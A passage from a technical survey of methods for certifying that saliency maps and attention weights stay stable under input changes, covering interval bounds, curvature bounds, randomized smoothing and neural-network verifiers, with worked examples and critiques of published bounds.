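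When weights and activations both vary, the method has to multiply one matrix of intervals by another. Let $A^\mu$ be the matrix of midpoints and $A^r$ the matrix of half-widths, and likewise for $B$. The lemma that Wicker and colleagues use says that every possible product lies within

$$A^\mu B^\mu \;\pm\; \big(|A^\mu| B^r + A^r |B^\mu| + A^r B^r\big).$$

The formula is quick to compute and easy to differentiate, which matters for training. For two numbers that both lie in $[1, 3]$, it gives $4 \pm 5$, or $[-1, 9]$, although the product can't fall below 1. The paper's appendix claims that the formula is exact unless one interval is centered on zero and the other isn't. This example contradicts the claim, since neither interval is centered on zero. The formula can also be exact in the supposed exception, as when it gives the correct range of $[-3, 3]$ for $[-1, 1]$ times $[1, 3]$. The bounds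 are still sound, because the formula never gives a range that is too narrow. For two numbers, the smallest and largest of the four products of endpoints give the exact range, and Wicker and colleagues suggest computing it this way once training is over.

The whole calculation takes about as long as four ordinary forward passes, however many activation regions the range contains.

### Where the slack comes from

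In the two-pixel example, the true maximum gap for β between 0 and 0.45 is 1.41, so the interval method's bound of 2.24 is more than 50% too high. With a tolerance of 1.5, exact search would certify the range, but the interval method would not.

Most of the slack comes from treating the pixels as independent. The intervals allow the image $(0.45, 0.5)$, in which the first pixel has its darkest value and the second its brightest. No amount of darkening produces this image, because darkening lowers both pixels together. Both neurons are off for this image, so the gradient is zero and the gap is 2. The rest of the slack comes from also treating the entries of the gradient as independent. The farthest points of the box, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, aren't the gradient of any image.

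Splitting the range removes all the slack here. If we bound β from 0 to 0.225 and from 0.225 to 0.45 separately, the second neuron is certain to stay on in both halves, and each half has a bound of exactly 1.41. These two quick calculations give the same answer as exact search. But in a deep network, every layer adds slack to the ranges it receives from the previous one, and a practical number of splits may not be enough.

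Wicker and colleagues found that the interval bounds were usually too loose to certify networks with ordinary training. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, a normally trained network's maps withstood attacks well, but the interval method could certify almost none of them. The method worked on convolutional networks with over half a million parameters, but they say it doesn't scale to VGG-16 and can't handle pooling or batch normalization, two common kinds of layer. Mixed-integer programming, an exact optimization method, would give tighter bounds, but its running time grows exponentially.

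### Training networks that pass

Because the bounds are differentiable, one can train a network to make them small. Wicker and colleagues add the widths of the gradient's intervals to the ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cert}} = \mathcal{L} + \alpha \sum_i \big(\overline{v}_i - \underline{v}_i\big),$$

where $\underline v_i$ and $\overline v_i$ are the computed lower and upper limits for entry $i$ and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero only if the gradient is constant over the whole range around each training input, which makes the network linear there. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, increasing the range far enough turned the network into a single straight-line classifier. So the penalty limits the very nonlinearity that lets a network learn complicated boundaries, and some loss of accuracy is to be expected.

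| Dataset | Task | Reported cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | income above or below $50,000 | none |
| German Credit | good or bad credit rating | none |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 2% per 0.01 of training range |
| PneumoniaMNIST | pneumonia in chest X-rays | 3% |
| DermaMNIST | skin conditions | 5% |
| BloodMNIST | types of stained blood cell | 20% |

Wicker and colleagues report that only their training method yielded certificates on all six datasets. The attacker tried to push gender into the five most important features for the two financial datasets, and to move the map into a corner of the picture for the images. In the main medical tests, they trained with a range of ±0.01 per pixel and certified ±0.025, as well as weight changes of up to 2.5 percent.

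They show most certified rates only as bar charts. One caption reports a rise in the certified rate from 0 to 73 percent of test images, with a 20 percent loss of accuracy. The caption names DermaMNIST, but the text gives the loss as 20 percent for BloodMNIST and 5 percent for DermaMNIST, so the 73 percent most likely belongs to BloodMNIST. If so, the clearest published figure comes from the dataset where certification reduced accuracy the most.

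The broadest certificate is for fully connected MNIST networks. It guarantees that no image with pixel values between 0 and 1 moves the saliency map into a corner. This guarantee is modest because MNIST corners are nearly always blank, so a network loses little if training makes it almost insensitive to them.

The thresholds make the rates hard to interpret. Each target map was a 5 × 5 block of ones near a corner, with zeros elsewhere, and an attack succeeded if the mean squared error from the target was at most 0.04. But a map of all zeros has an error of 25/784, or about 0.032, so it would count as a successful attack. The actual tests probably involved further scaling. A separate test for arbitrary changes compared the length of the worst-case map with that of the original and set the limit at 2. Going by that description, a map with every sign reversed would pass, because its length is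 unchanged.

The size of the gradients matters here, as it did for attention inconsistency. On PneumoniaMNIST, the average interval width was 10.2 after ordinary training, 0.026 after training that certifies only the label, and about a hundred times smaller than that with the penalty on maps. These widths are absolute, so part of the improvement could come from smaller gradients. In a comparison over narrower ranges, a simple penalty on gradient size also produced some certificates, which suggests that it does, but certified training did considerably better.

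In one experiment, certified training also made the maps more informative. Wicker and colleagues biased the financial networks by giving a random share of the majority group positive labels and the same share of the minority group negative labels. They then measured what fraction of the map's total size fell on the sensitive feature. The bias was much easier to see in the maps of networks with certified training, probably because a nearly linear network has a consistent gradient. The researchers still warn against using this test in place of a proper fairness evaluation.

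### Limiting the curvature

The other approach starts from the fact that a gradient can change quickly only where the score surface bends sharply. The bending is described by the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the map's $i$-th entry changes as feature $j$ rises. If an image moves in a straight line from $x$ to $x + r$, these changes add up to

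$$\nabla f(x+r) - \nabla f(x) = \int_0^1 H(x + tr)\, r \, dt,$$

and therefore

$$\lVert\nabla f(x+r) - \nabla f(x)\rVert_2 \;\le\; \lVert r\rVert_2 \cdot \max_{0\le t\le 1}\lVert H(x+tr)\rVert.$$

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, prove a version for curved paths, in which the path's length replaces $\lVert r\rVert$. They measure $H$ by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

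This is a proof if $H$ has a known upper limit along the entire path. Dombrowski and colleagues derive such a limit from the sizes of the weight matrices and the largest first and second derivatives of the activation function, but it is enormous for a deep network. One of their six-layer networks has an average weight norm of about 11 and a reported Hessian norm of about 92. Putting six layers with that weight norm into the formula gives a limit of around $10^{13}$. The comparison is only rough, because the theorem covers fully connected networks and this one is convolutional, but a limit that high is too loose to give a useful guarantee.

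The formula is more useful as a guide to training, since it shows which quantities to reduce. Dombrowski and colleagues tried weight decay, which keeps weights small, and a smoother activation function called softplus,

$$\mathrm{sp}_\kappa(z) = \frac1\kappa \ln\big(1 + e^{\kappa z}\big),$$

which looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. The corner becomes sharper as κ rises. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, and measured the correlation between gradient maps before and after adding random noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 2.5 percent of the pixel range.

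| Weight decay | Activation | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | ReLU | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| 0.0005 | ReLU | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | ReLU | 81.4% | 0.64 |
| 0.0005 | softplus, κ = 10 | 88.8% | 0.49 |
| 0.0005 | softplus, κ = 1 | 86.8% | 0.63 |
| 0.0005 | softplus, κ = 0.5 | 85.4% | 0.67 |

Moderate weight decay improved both accuracy and stability, so it is worth using even if only accurate labels matter. Stronger weight decay improved stability further but reduced accuracy. Adding a direct penalty on the Hessian to weight decay and softplus with κ = 10 raised the correlation to 0.73. Computing the full Hessian would require one backward pass per pixel, so the penalty used an estimate of its norm instead. The estimate came from multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, which takes only one extra backward pass per vector. Correlation ignores the overall scale of a map, so smaller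 gradients can't explain these gains. But the test used random noise, and a deliberate search for the worst change would presumably have found lower correlations.

Wang and Kong get much smaller bounds by using the curvature at the original image alone. They assume that the attribution $g$ is linear throughout a small ball around the image, so that $g(x+r) = g(x) + Hr$, where $H$ is now the derivative of the attribution. For a gradient map, this is the Hessian. The squared change in the map is then

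$$\lVert Hr\rVert_2^2 = r^{\top} H^{\top} H\, r \;\le\; \lambda_{\max}\,\lVert r\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H^{\top}H$. Its square root is the largest singular value of $H$, written $\xi_{\max}$, which is the most that $H$ can stretch any vector of length one. For noise of length at most ε,

$$\lVert g(x+r) - g(x)\rVert_2 \;\le\; \xi_{\max}\,\varepsilon.$$

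The argument also works for other gradient-based attribution methods, such as integrated gradients. Requiring the label to stay the same doesn't lower this bound in their analysis. The worst change occurs in two opposite directions, $r$ and $-r$, and keeping the original class ahead of the runner-up rules out at most one of them.

The bound on cosine distance described earlier follows from geometry. If the map $m$ can move by at most $T$, its tip stays inside a ball of radius $T$ around its original position. Of all the lines from the origin that touch this ball, a tangent makes the widest angle with $m$, so the angle $\theta$ between the original and changed maps satisfies $\sin\theta \le T/\lVert m\rVert_2$. Taking the cosine of $\theta$ gives the bound.

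When every pixel can change independently by up to ε, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even under the linear assumption. Wang and Kong use the simpler bound

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j}\big|(H^{\top}H)_{ij}\big|},$$

which assumes that every term in the sum takes its largest possible value at once.

### ReLU networks have to be smoothed first

The singular-value bound is useless for an ordinary ReLU network. The gradient is constant within each activation region, so the second derivatives are zero and the bound is zero for every ε. In the two-pixel network, $H$ is zero at a darkening of 0.19, but the map jumps by 1.41 as soon as β passes 0.2. The bound doesn't account for this jump because all the curvature is on the boundaries between regions.

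In an appendix, Dombrowski and colleagues bound the change by counting the boundaries that a path crosses and limiting the jump at each one. This requires information about the activation regions, which is what makes exact search slow. Wang and Kong instead replace the ReLUs with softplus functions.

The second derivative of softplus is at most κ/4, so a network with softplus always has finite curvature. In the two-pixel network with κ = 10, the jump at 0.2 becomes gradual, but the map still moves by 1.36 between darkenings of 0 and 0.4, nearly as far as before. Smoothing therefore helps certify small changes to an image, but not a range wide enough to contain the whole transition.

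A certificate for the smoothed network also doesn't guarantee anything about the original one. If someone swaps the activations only to compute the maps, the certified maps describe a slightly different function from the one that makes the decisions. Training with softplus from the start avoids this. Even then, a low κ alone doesn't guarantee stable maps, because rescaling the weights and biases can produce a network with a different κ that computes the same function. Dombrowski and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch don't compensate for a low κ in this way.

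### When the attribution isn't linear

The bound assumes local linearity, which can fail, as the smoothed two-pixel network shows. At the image $(0.8, 0.4)$ with κ = 10, the largest singular value is 2.10, so the bound on the change for noise of length up to 0.1 is 0.21. But darkening both pixels equally until the image has moved by 0.1 changes the map by 0.34. The bound is too small because it uses only the curvature at the starting image, and the surface bends more sharply closer to the switching point.

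A sound bound has to cover the curvature at every image in the ball. Here, the limit of κ/4 on each second derivative means no singular value can exceed 5, so the map can't change by more than 0.5 or turn by more than about 16 degrees. This bound is looser than 0.21, but it holds throughout the ball.

Wang and Kong tested their bound on networks with six kinds of robust training, which tends to make attributions smoother. For noise of limited L2 length, they used integrated gradients and attacked each image 20 times. Depending on the training method, 1.3 to 6.2 percent of the attacked maps fell outside the basic bound on MNIST, 0 to 6.2 percent on Fashion-MNIST, and 0 to 0.4 percent on CIFAR-10. A bound that fails this often can't serve as a certificate, though it may still be a good estimate.

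They therefore multiply the bound by a correction factor for each image. They move the image by ε in the direction $v_{\max}$ in which the linear approximation predicts the largest change, and measure how far the map really moves:

$$c = \max\left\{1,\; \frac{\lVert g(x + \varepsilon v_{\max}) - g(x)\rVert_2}{\xi_{\max}\,\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

None of the attacked maps fell outside the corrected bound. But the correction factor $c$ depends on a test in a single direction, $v_{\max}$, whose sign is arbitrary. In the example above, if $v_{\max}$ points towards darker images, $c$ is 1.6 and the corrected bound is 0.34, which is exactly right. If it points towards brighter ones, the map moves by only 0.12, $c$ stays at 1, and the bound of 0.21 is still too low.

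Over 10 million attacks support the bounds, which is a lot of evidence but not a proof. For the L2 tests, Wang and Kong cite the standard version of projected gradient descent, an attack designed to change the label. If they used it unmodified, it wasn't designed to cause large changes in the map. The tests with independent pixel changes did use an attack on maps, by Ghorbani and colleagues, and found no violations. But the bound in those tests is looser, which can hide errors in the linear assumption. For one MNIST network, the average bound was 64 degrees, while the attacks turned the maps by 13 degrees on average.

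### Bounds for a map that should move

All of these bounds measure change from the original map, which sets the expected change to zero, as does the brightness rule that Munakata and colleagues use. However, the sets of images they cover are a poor match for brightness changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so darkening all of them by 0.1 moves the image by an L2 distance of about 5.5, or 55 times the noise length in Wang and Kong's tests on that dataset. Their tests with independent pixel changes of up to 0.1 do include this darkening, but they also include many images that no lighting could produce. The average bounds in those tests are 35 to 45 degrees.

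For a translation, the new map should be compared with the expected map, but the bound compares it with the original. By the triangle inequality, adding the distance between the original and expected maps gives a valid bound. However, this makes a network look unstable even when its map shifts exactly as expected. In the row of five pixels that shifted by one place, the added distance alone is about 7.5.

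Intervals could handle a moving map if they started from the perturbation parameters θ instead of the pixels. We would choose a small range of θ, compute the resulting range of each pixel with the perturbation layers that Munakata and colleagues place in front of the classifier, and then run the forward and backward passes as before. The same range of θ also gives an interval for each entry of the expected map $\tilde g(\theta, m)$. Subtracting one set of intervals from the other gives a bound on the gap. The theory for this already exists, but neither Wicker and colleagues nor the two papers on curvature apply it to moving maps.

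The main difficulty would again be lost dependencies. Suppose a smooth network's map follows the five-pixel picture perfectly through shifts from a quarter to three-quarters of a pixel, so the true gap is always zero. The interval calculation still gives a bound of 3.74, because it allows the actual map to be at one end of its range while the expected map is at the other. The bound shrinks in proportion to the width of the range of shifts, so dividing that range into four equal pieces lowers the bound on each to 0.94, which is within a tolerance of 1.

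With two parameters, a grid of 100 by 100 pieces would take the equivalent of about 40,000 forward passes, a modest amount of computation for a small network. The bounds might not be tight enough, however. By the earlier estimate, a network with 800 neurons has about 2.8 million activation regions in such a space, so each piece would cover around 280 regions, and its intervals would have to contain the maps of all of them.

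### What general-purpose verifiers can handle

Verifiers for ordinary output properties have become good at this combination of bounding and splitting. The leading ones also get tighter bounds than plain intervals by enclosing each neuron between two linear functions of the input, which preserves many of the dependencies that intervals lose. In the two-pixel network with β as the input, the second neuron receives $(0.9 - \beta) - (0.5 - \beta)$. The β terms cancel to leave 0.4, so the verifier can prove that the neuron stays on. The bound on the gap is then 1.41 without any splitting.

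*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports how such tools performed on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, so writing a dedicated verifier for saliency maps may no longer be much of an obstacle.

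The benchmarks include VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, and small vision transformers with two or three layers. Some cover semantic perturbations of the input. One tests whether a classifier's label stays the same when a camera moves by a hundredth of a millimeter or turns by a tiny fraction of a degree. It gives the verifier separate lower and upper limits for each pixel, which leaves out how the pixels change together, as in the darkening example. Another uses a generative network to produce sheared digits as input to an MNIST classifier.

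Even so, label verification is far from solved. In tests for a new benchmark, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, although the networks had been trained specifically to be certifiable. Such training can also make networks much less accurate. One of those tested classifies only 57 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Ladner and colleagues describe 23 of the 30 benchmarks, and none of those 23 concerns gradients or explanations. The names of the other seven suggest that they test output properties too. Several benchmarks include monotonicity, the property closest to a saliency property, which requires that an output never fall when a certain input rises. A proof that a score never falls as feature $i$ rises anywhere in a box of inputs also proves that the map's $i$-th entry is never negative in that box, but it doesn't bound the entry's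 size.

One could in principle submit a full saliency property to the competition. The backward pass consists of multiplications and on-off factors, so it can be written as a second network whose outputs are the entries of the map. The limit on the gap then becomes an ordinary output property. VNN-LIB 2.0, the format the competition introduced in 2026, supports nonlinear operations and several networks in one problem. The on-off factors jump from 0 to 1, which is awkward for methods that rely on linear bounds. However, the competition's traffic-sign networks already contain similar jumps because they reduce values to plus or minus one.

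## What can be certified by adding random noise?

Interval and curvature bounds both require the network's weights and become loose in deep networks. Randomized smoothing avoids these problems by adding random noise to many copies of an image and combining their saliency maps. It needs only the maps, so it works for ImageNet-scale classifiers. However, the certificate applies to the combined map, which can differ from the original image's map.

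### Why a majority vote resists small changes

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed the standard version for labels. For maps, we can start with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain pixel is in the top tenth of the map. We add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, answer the question for the noisy copy, and repeat. Let $p$ be the probability of the more frequent answer. That answer keeps its majority for every image within an L2 distance of

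$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. If σ is 0.25 and $p$ is at least 0.9, then $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is at least 1.28 and the radius is about 0.32.

The proof starts from the fact that changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so most of the votes carry over. Cohen and colleagues show that votes disappear fastest when a flat boundary perpendicular to δ separates the "yes" images from the "no" images. The share of "yes" votes then falls from $p$ to

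$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma\big),$$

which reaches one half exactly at the radius $R$. They also prove that no larger radius is possible without knowing more about the function.

In the two-pixel network from the exact search, we can ask whether the first pixel's gradient is larger in absolute value than the second's. The answer is "yes" only when both neurons are on. At the undarkened image $(0.9, 0.5)$ with σ = 0.25, the answer is "yes" for about 76 percent of the noisy copies (if we don't clip their values to between 0 and 1). The certified radius is 0.18, while the majority answer actually stays "yes" for changes of up to 0.21. At a darkening of 0.19, just before the map jumps, the answer is "yes" for only 46 percent of the copies. The smoothed answer there is therefore "no", although the original map still gives the first pixel all the weight.

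Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a real network, so Cohen and colleagues count the votes of $n$ copies and calculate a lower limit on $p$ that is wrong with probability at most α. If all the copies agree, this limit is $\alpha^{1/n}$. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, the limit is 0.933, so even a unanimous vote can't certify a radius above 1.5σ. With 10,000 copies, the maximum radius is 3.2σ, so a hundred times as much computation only about doubles it.

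### The overlap of the top k pixels

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, first applied this idea to saliency maps. They extend the argument from votes to averages of any score between 0 and 1, a general principle that *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also describes. If an image changes by at most ρ, then $\Phi^{-1}$ of an average score changes by at most ρ/σ. One pixel's score may fall while another's rises, so two pixels with averages $a$ and $b$ are certain to keep their order if

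$$\Phi^{-1}(a) - \Phi^{-1}(b) \;\ge\; \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}.$$

For example, with σ = 0.25, a pixel whose saliency score averages 0.8 under the noise will still rank above one that averages 0.5 after any change to the input of up to about 0.1.

Levine and colleagues use these comparisons to compute a lower bound on the overlap of the top $K$ features. They find the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th feature is certain to stay ahead of the $(2K-i)$-th, which guarantees that at least $i$ of the top $K$ remain. For example, suppose $K$ is 10 and the seventh feature is certain to stay ahead of the thirteenth. If fewer than seven of the top ten remained, at least four other features would have replaced them, and at least one of these would have come from rank 14 or below. The original top seven all stay ahead of that feature, so they would also be in the top ten, contradicting the assumption that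 fewer than seven remained.

The method failed on SmoothGrad, even after they took absolute values and scaled each map to lie between 0 and 1. An ImageNet picture has $n = 150{,}528$ input values, and the sampling error has to stay under control for all of them at once. With $q$ noisy copies and a total error probability of α, each average may be off by

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2n/\alpha)}{2q}}.$$

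For α = 0.05 and the usual 50 copies, $c$ is 0.395, so two scores have to differ by at least 0.79 even before allowing for any change to the image. With 8,192 copies, $c$ falls to 0.031, but the certificates were still nearly worthless. A likely reason is that a few very large gradients push most of the scaled scores close to zero.

*Sparsified SmoothGrad* solves this by setting a fixed share of the largest entries in each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. A feature's score is the share of copies in which it makes the top group. If the top group is a tenth of the features, the average score is 0.1, so at most a fifth of the features can score 0.5 or higher. A feature that makes the top tenth in at least half of the copies is therefore in the top fifth of the smoothed map. With enough copies, it stays roughly within that top fifth when the input changes by an amount that is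 small compared with σ.

This version gave useful certificates for a ResNet-50 on 64 ImageNet images. They covered the top fifth of the features and changes of up to ρ = 0.03, enough to alter a single input value by about 8 levels out of 255. Levine and colleagues also tested whether training a network to resist attacks on its labels would protect its saliency maps. On MNIST, the top-$K$ overlap under attack was 58.5 percent with this training and 57.3 percent without it.

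### A verdict for each pixel

An overlap of, say, 60 percent doesn't show which pixels an engineer can rely on. Anani and colleagues therefore certify each pixel separately. They mark the top $K$ percent of pixels in each noisy map as important and the rest as unimportant, then let the noisy copies vote on each pixel. A pixel gets a verdict if one side's probability exceeds a threshold τ, and the method abstains otherwise. All verdicts share the radius

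$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

In the main experiments, σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75 give a radius of 0.10.

This procedure treats the map as a segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of a picture. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) had already shown how to certify segmentations. Its method abstains on unstable pixels so that a single one can't ruin the certificate for the whole picture. It uses one batch of noisy copies to guess each pixel's majority class and a separate batch to test the guess, because using the same votes twice would bias the test.

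Testing many pixels at once requires a correction. If each test had an error probability of 0.001, we would expect up to 50 false verdicts in a picture with 50,176 pixels. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error by the number of pixels. For τ = 0.75 and 100 copies, certifying a single pixel requires 89 matching votes, but certifying all the pixels together requires 96 per pixel.

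When Anani and colleagues raised τ to 0.95, the share of certified pixels fell to zero for every attribution method, because even a unanimous vote among 100 copies is too little evidence for such a high threshold. Under the simple correction, certifying a single pixel would take at least 346 copies.

Fischer and colleagues state their theorem more strongly than their proof allows. According to the theorem, a certified pixel keeps its verdict throughout the radius, but the proof shows only that the majority stays on the same side. If τ is 0.75, a pixel with 76 percent of the votes can drop to about 51 percent at the edge of the radius, where the same rule would abstain. The pixel would need about 91 percent for its verdict to be guaranteed throughout the radius. So the certificate rules out a change from "important" to "unimportant", but not a change from "important" to no verdict. The localization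 scores that Anani and colleagues describe as certified can therefore change within the radius.

### Twelve attribution methods on five networks

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152 and VGG-11. They tested only 10 on the transformer ViT-B/16 because they didn't adapt the other two to it. They used 100 ImageNet images that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 classified with high confidence, so the results may be worse for typical images. They computed maps at the input and at the final spatial layer, and enlarged the coarse maps from the final layer to the size of the image.

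At the input, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the score changes. The other methods based on backpropagation, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients, had almost no certified pixels. All the methods did better at the final layer. Larger radii mostly reduced the share of certified pixels because they required more noise.

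To test localization, Anani and colleagues arranged four images of different classes in a grid and measured what share of the pixels certified as important fell in the correct quarter. A random map would score 25 percent. With $K$ = 10, RISE, LRP and occlusion (which slides a mask across the picture) were nearly perfect at the input. The plain gradient also did well there, but on very few certified pixels. At the final layer of the convolutional networks, the gradient had one of the highest certification rates but was no better than random at localization. Its maps there were stable but uninformative because they showed almost the same grid pattern for every image.

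To test faithfulness, Anani and colleagues deleted the pixels certified as important from images given to ResNet-18, starting with the most important, and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. At the input, deleting the pixels certified for LRP and RISE caused the steepest initial drops. This comparison favors methods that certify more pixels, because more of the image is deleted for them. At the final layer, deleting the plain gradient's uninformative grid pattern also caused a steep drop, which they attribute to artifacts from the deletion.

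They conclude that RISE and LRP offer the best balance of the three properties, but RISE takes far more computation. Each RISE map uses 6,000 masks, so certifying one image with 100 noisy copies takes about 600,000 forward passes.

### Averaging over a ball of noise

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, try to certify the cosine similarity of whole maps. They draw the noise uniformly from a ball of radius $r$ and average the resulting maps. When the image changes, the ball moves with it, and only the parts of the two balls that don't overlap can make the averages differ. If no single map is longer than $M$, the average map $h$ changes by at most

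$$A = M\,\frac{V_U}{V_S},$$

where $V_S$ is the volume of one ball and $V_U$ is the volume that belongs to exactly one of the two. They conclude that the cosine similarity between the old and new averages is at least

$$\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2 + A^2}}.$$

The last step wrongly assumes that the worst change is perpendicular to $h$. The tangent argument from Wang and Kong's earlier paper gives a wider angle. The correct lower bound on the cosine similarity is $\sqrt{1 - A^2/\lVert h\rVert^2}$, and it applies only if $A$ is smaller than $\lVert h\rVert$. A counterexample to the published formula is an attribution that is zero where the balls overlap, points one way in the rest of the first ball, and points the opposite way in the rest of the second. The two averages then have a cosine similarity of −1, while the published formula gives a lower bound of 0.45.

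If a published bound is below 0.71, $A$ exceeds $\lVert h\rVert$ and the bound guarantees nothing. All the bounds that Wang and Kong print for fixed noise radii are below 0.71, ranging from 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet. They attacked 200,000 MNIST images per setting without finding a violation, but that doesn't make the proof valid.

Even the corrected formula would be of little use for large images, because in 150,528 dimensions, two balls of radius 3.5 with centers 0.5 apart share almost no volume. To guarantee a cosine of 0.9 for changes of up to 0.5, $r$ would have to be about 350, even if every noisy copy had the same map. Noise that large would typically change each input value by about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, making the picture unrecognizable. Wang and Kong report a required radius of 74.6, but their own formula gives at least 315.

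### How small the certified changes are

The radius of 0.10 for individual pixels is also small. If input values run from 0 to 1, it allows one value to change by about 25 levels out of 255. Darkening a color photograph by one level everywhere, the faintest darkening possible, is a change with an L2 length of about 1.5, fifteen times the radius. Moving a single white pixel by one place on a black background has a length of about 2.4. So these certificates cover faint noise and small deliberate changes, but not ordinary changes in lighting or position.

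A larger radius requires more noise, which hides detail and can change what the network recognizes. In the ImageNet experiments by Cohen and colleagues, the smoothed classifier's accuracy fell from 67 percent at σ = 0.25 to 57 percent at 0.50 and 44 percent at 1.00, even though they trained the networks on noisy images. A network without such training may respond to heavy noise in ways that have little to do with its decision on the clean image. Its smoothed map can then be very stable but explain that decision poorly.

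One advantage over a tolerance on distance is that top-$K$ membership doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

Work from 2026 applies similar ideas to other kinds of explanation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) smooths over the dataset instead of the image. Researchers often use a set of examples to choose a "circuit", the part of a network they think performs a certain task. The method certifies which components would stay in or out of the circuit after a limited number of edits to that set. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, study classifiers that take a vote over random subsets of the input features, and compute attributions from the same votes. They prove protection against attacks that keep the explanation the same when it should change.

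### Adding noise to the brightness instead

The most direct way to certify a map against semantic perturbations would be to add noise to the parameter θ instead of the pixels. Fischer and colleagues note that their segmentation method can be combined with smoothing over transformations such as rotations, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have used this to certify a saliency map. *Interpretable but Fragile?*, a 2026 study of geometric and semantic changes, adds noise to a network's internal features and predicted concepts, not to the parameters of the changes. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) uses the expected map under geometric transformations as a training signal.

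The same theorem would apply to brightness in one dimension, because once the original image is fixed, the answer for each pixel depends only on the darkening β. If the noise in β has a standard deviation of 0.2 and 90 percent of the copies agree, the majority answer is certain to stay the same under any brightness change of up to 0.26. For a color photograph in which no values are cut off, a change of 0.26 corresponds to an L2 distance of about 99, roughly a thousand times the radius of 0.10.

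This certificate would hold for someone who starts from the original image. An engineer who has only a darkened copy can't reproduce the same votes if some pixels have reached zero, because brightening the copy doesn't restore them. For translation, we would also have to move each noisy map back before the vote. Shifts by part of a pixel would be a problem because they blend neighboring pixels, so two half-pixel shifts don't give the same result as one whole-pixel shift.

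Unlike exact search, smoothing over brightness would be practical for a network as large as VGG-16. But a vote across brightness levels could miss a failure. If the map collapsed only within a narrow band of brightness, most copies would fall outside that band, and the pixel could still receive a certificate.

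## Can a transformer's attention weights be certified?

One can prove that attention weights in the first layer of a small transformer keep their pattern when the input changes slightly. For deeper layers, the best available method relies partly on sampling, so its results are less certain. In both cases, the certificate covers only the attention weights, not how much they affect the output.

### How a head computes its weights

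An attention head multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to get a query $Q$, a key $K$ and a value $V$. To update token $i$, it compares that token's query with every token's key, turns the resulting scores into weights, and uses the weights to average the values:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{Q_i^{\top}K_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{a_{ik}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j s_{ij}V_j,$$

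where $d_h$ is the length of the query. The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the total makes them sum to one. For example, if queries and keys are single numbers, a query of 1 and keys of 2, 1 and 0 give scores of 2, 1 and 0 and weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Attention weights are computed in the forward pass, so a verifier can bound them without bounding a gradient, as a gradient map would require. They also avoid the scale problem, because rescaling the class scores doesn't change them. But they don't reflect the value vectors or anything computed after the attention head. A token with a weight of 0.67 contributes nothing to the head's output if its value vector is zero.

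### Three properties and one constraint

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify three properties of a head. They let every number in the tokens' input vectors vary independently by up to ε and require one of the following for all the resulting inputs:

- The $k$ tokens with the largest weights stay the same.
- The total weight on a chosen set of tokens stays at or above a threshold τ.
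- The entropy of the weights, $-\sum_j s_j \ln s_j$, stays within a certain range.

Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. With three tokens, it is 0 if one token gets all the weight and about 1.10 if all three get the same. The weights above have an entropy of 0.83.

Requiring the weights to sum to one can turn a failed check into a successful one. In an example from the paper, the first weight lies in $[0.5, 0.7]$, the second in $[0.3, 0.5]$ and the third in $[0.2, 0.4]$. Treated separately, these intervals allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5, so the first token isn't certain to rank first. With the sum constraint, the first weight leads the second by 0.2.

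This example makes the constraint look more useful for ranking than it is. The three lower limits already sum to one, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the upper limits are unreachable. If weights that sum to one can reach both ends of every interval, the constraint can't improve a comparison between two tokens, because one token can take its lowest value and the other its highest while the remaining weights adjust to keep the sum at one. This applies to the formula that Zhang and colleagues give for turning score intervals into weight intervals, since the ends it produces are reachable.

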